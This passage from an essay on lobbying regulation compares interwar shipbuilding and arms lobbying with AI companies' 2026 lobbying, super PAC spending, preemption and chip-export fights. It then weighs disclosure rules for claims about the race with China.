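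Shipbuilders had spent $143,000 seeking an earlier shipping law in 1928. Under the 1936 rule, their payments to lobbyists for such a campaign would have appeared in monthly reports while Congress was still considering the bill. But Shearer would not have had to file anything for his work at the Geneva conference or on a naval cruiser bill, because the rule covered only lobbying of Congress and the Commission about merchant shipping.

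The Commission depended on companies and lobbyists to report their own activities, and no famous prosecution followed. Its subsidies were probably its best means of enforcement, since a company hoping for one had reason not to offend the Commission.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 grew out of a House inquiry into Nazi propaganda. Publicists and other representatives of foreign governments, parties or companies had to register with the State Department, file their contracts, disclose their pay, and update the information every six months. The Act exempted diplomats and people engaged only in ordinary private trade. Anyone who failed to register could be fined $1,000 and imprisoned for two years. A New York publicist hired by Vickers would have had to register, but a salesman who only took orders for its guns could have claimed the trade exemption. The Act would not have covered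 Shearer either, because he worked for American shipyards.

Enforcement moved to the Justice Department in 1942. Prosecutors used the Act actively during the Second World War, but between 1966 and 2015 they brought only seven criminal cases. In February 2025 the attorney general told them to reserve criminal charges for conduct resembling espionage.

### What AI companies spend in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Older technology companies have larger lobbying operations. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One, a campaign group, counted 111 lobbyists working for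 Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the second quarter.

Company totals leave out some lobbying spending. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve chip makers' ability to sell to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board he sat, so it would not have shown up in Nvidia's own lobbying reports.

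Election spending is larger still, and most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its main rival, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

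The two networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future was on the losing side of the competitive race where it had spent the most, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. By then it had become cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

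These results make the money look wasted, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that the spending was clearly not working. Election results can't show whether Bores's loss deterred other legislators from introducing similar bills. Bores himself thought the spending had drawn attention to AI, which would encourage such bills.

### State laws, federal override and chip exports

The companies' main domestic dispute is over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Leading the Future wants it to, while Public First would accept this only with adequate federal safeguards, so the two sides are closer than their advertisements suggest. Both support some limits on AI, including protections for children, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website.

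Proposals in Congress reflect the same bargain. A House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it offered more in return by placing a legal duty of care on AI companies and giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

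Companies and the White House have also tried to influence state politicians directly. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made AI money a campaign issue and won a seat in the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

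Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip export limits in the annual defence bill, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September. By 3 December they seemed to be losing, because congressional leaders had agreed to include the limits. That week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was answering questions in Congress amid a scandal over national security, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

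### Companies that ask for stricter rules

Unlike the munitions companies the Nye Committee investigated, Anthropic lobbies for some limits. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the company's main lobbying subjects. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to the super PACs. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and pointed to the vast sums going to political groups, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

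Anthropic had also endorsed California's transparency law in 2025. It said it would prefer a federal standard, but that AI development would continue before Washington acted, and that without a common rule, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. This last point is a good argument for regulation, since a company can be more cautious without falling behind if its competitors must be equally cautious.

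The rules Anthropic has backed also suit its business. A law requiring what a company already does costs it little, and because Anthropic doesn't sell to China, chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors but not its own sales. This doesn't make its reasons insincere. But the rules mostly concern safety and the supply of chips to rivals, and they would not stop an American developer from training a larger model as soon as it could.

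### Arguments that rest on China

Nearly every side in these disputes appeals to competition with China. Opponents of state AI laws say regulation would slow American companies. Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic, say access to the chips would help China catch up. Nvidia has argued that if it cannot sell to Chinese developers, they will turn to domestic chips and America will lose its influence. These arguments conflict about what China would do, but each supports the policy its sponsor would prefer for commercial reasons.

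Some of the messages barely mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, a branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate who went on to win the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" and did not explicitly mention AI.

Glickman, Kak and Myers West, critics of the industry, argue that this reasoning makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic. Their criticism applies best to claims that nobody can check, such as the claim that one more state law would lose the race. It applies less well to the claim that a Chinese model has matched an American one on a particular test, which can be checked.

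### What existing rules cover

American law already regulates much of this activity, though none of the rules below was written with AI in mind.

| Rule | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 | Quarterly reports of spending, subjects, lobbyists and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted | What they argued, which officials they met, and general advertising |
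| Campaign finance law | Super PACs report donors and spending | Donors to nonprofits, which can pass money on |
| Ban on contributions by federal contractors | Companies with federal contracts may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections | Executives and investors giving their own money |
| Limits on former officials | Ex-senators may not lobby Congress for two years; many senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one | Advising a company's lobbyists from the first day |

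The lobbying law has a second gap, which matters for companies with famous leaders. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their working time for the company over three months. A chief executive who has dinner with the president twice a year falls well below that threshold, although those dinners may matter more than all the work of the company's registered lobbyists.

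Campaign finance reports can also be uninformative. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. The Federal Election Commission can act on such a complaint only if four of its six members agree, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

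OpenAI and Anthropic both received defence contracts in 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI became one of Leading the Future's largest donors, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million to Public First. The ban on political contributions by federal contractors did not stop them because each used his own money. Anthropic itself gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition would help keep the gift legal, but the gift could still free the nonprofit's other money for campaigns.

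Limits on former officials are weakest for those who wrote general rules. The permanent ban on switching sides covers only matters involving specific parties, such as one contract or one licence application. An official who negotiated a cloud contract with a developer may never represent that developer on the contract, but one who wrote an export rule for the whole industry may represent a developer on that rule after the cooling-off period. For people moving from industry into government, the main safeguard is a ban on handling matters that affect their own finances, which the government can waive. The venture capitalist David Sacks received such waivers in 2025 when he became President Trump's adviser on AI.

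### A rule for claims about the race

A rule that directly regulated what companies tell officials about rival countries would have to define a race claim. The definition might be a statement that a foreign rival is ahead or about to take the lead, made to influence a law, contract or budget. The rule would also have to specify who must comply, what evidence they must produce and who judges that evidence.

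Banning false claims would fail in most cases because predictions are hard to prove false. The First Amendment also protects much false speech, as the Supreme Court held in 2012 when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. A 1961 case was closer to Shearer's. American railroads had secretly financed a publicity campaign against truckers and made it look like the work of independent groups. The Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the campaign, even if it was deceptive, because the railroads were seeking action from government.

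One important exception is that knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is already a crime. A developer that gave the Commerce Department invented test results for a Chinese model could face prosecution. The same law covers Congress much more narrowly, mainly in administrative matters and formal investigations, so repeating the lie to a senator in an informal conversation would probably not be an offence.

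A disclosure requirement is more likely to survive in court than a ban. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, and in 2010 it upheld disclosure for election advertising in the same decision that freed companies to spend on it. But a law that singled out statements about China would regulate speech by its content, which American courts rarely allow. A broader rule could avoid that problem by requiring every registered lobbyist to file any written material they give officials, on any subject, within ten days. If a company told officials in a briefing paper that Chinese developers were two months behind, rivals and researchers could then see which tests the company cited and which it left out.

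Lobbyists could avoid such a rule by making their most doubtful claims aloud, and it would not cover chief executives unless Congress also changed the 20 percent test. The president of the Bath Iron Works would not have had to file anything either, because he took his story about Japan to a newspaper publisher. Small charities that lobby would also have to do the same paperwork as Meta.

Discouraging such warnings too much would also be a mistake, because governments need to hear them from people who know the industry. An aircraft maker who told a British minister in 1935 that Germany was building a large air force would have been right, though he would also have wanted orders. It would help to have someone else check such claims. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre did this in September 2025, when it published a comparison that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged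 behind American ones. But the department also promotes American technology, so it has its own stake in the comparison, much as the Navy had in reports about foreign cruisers.
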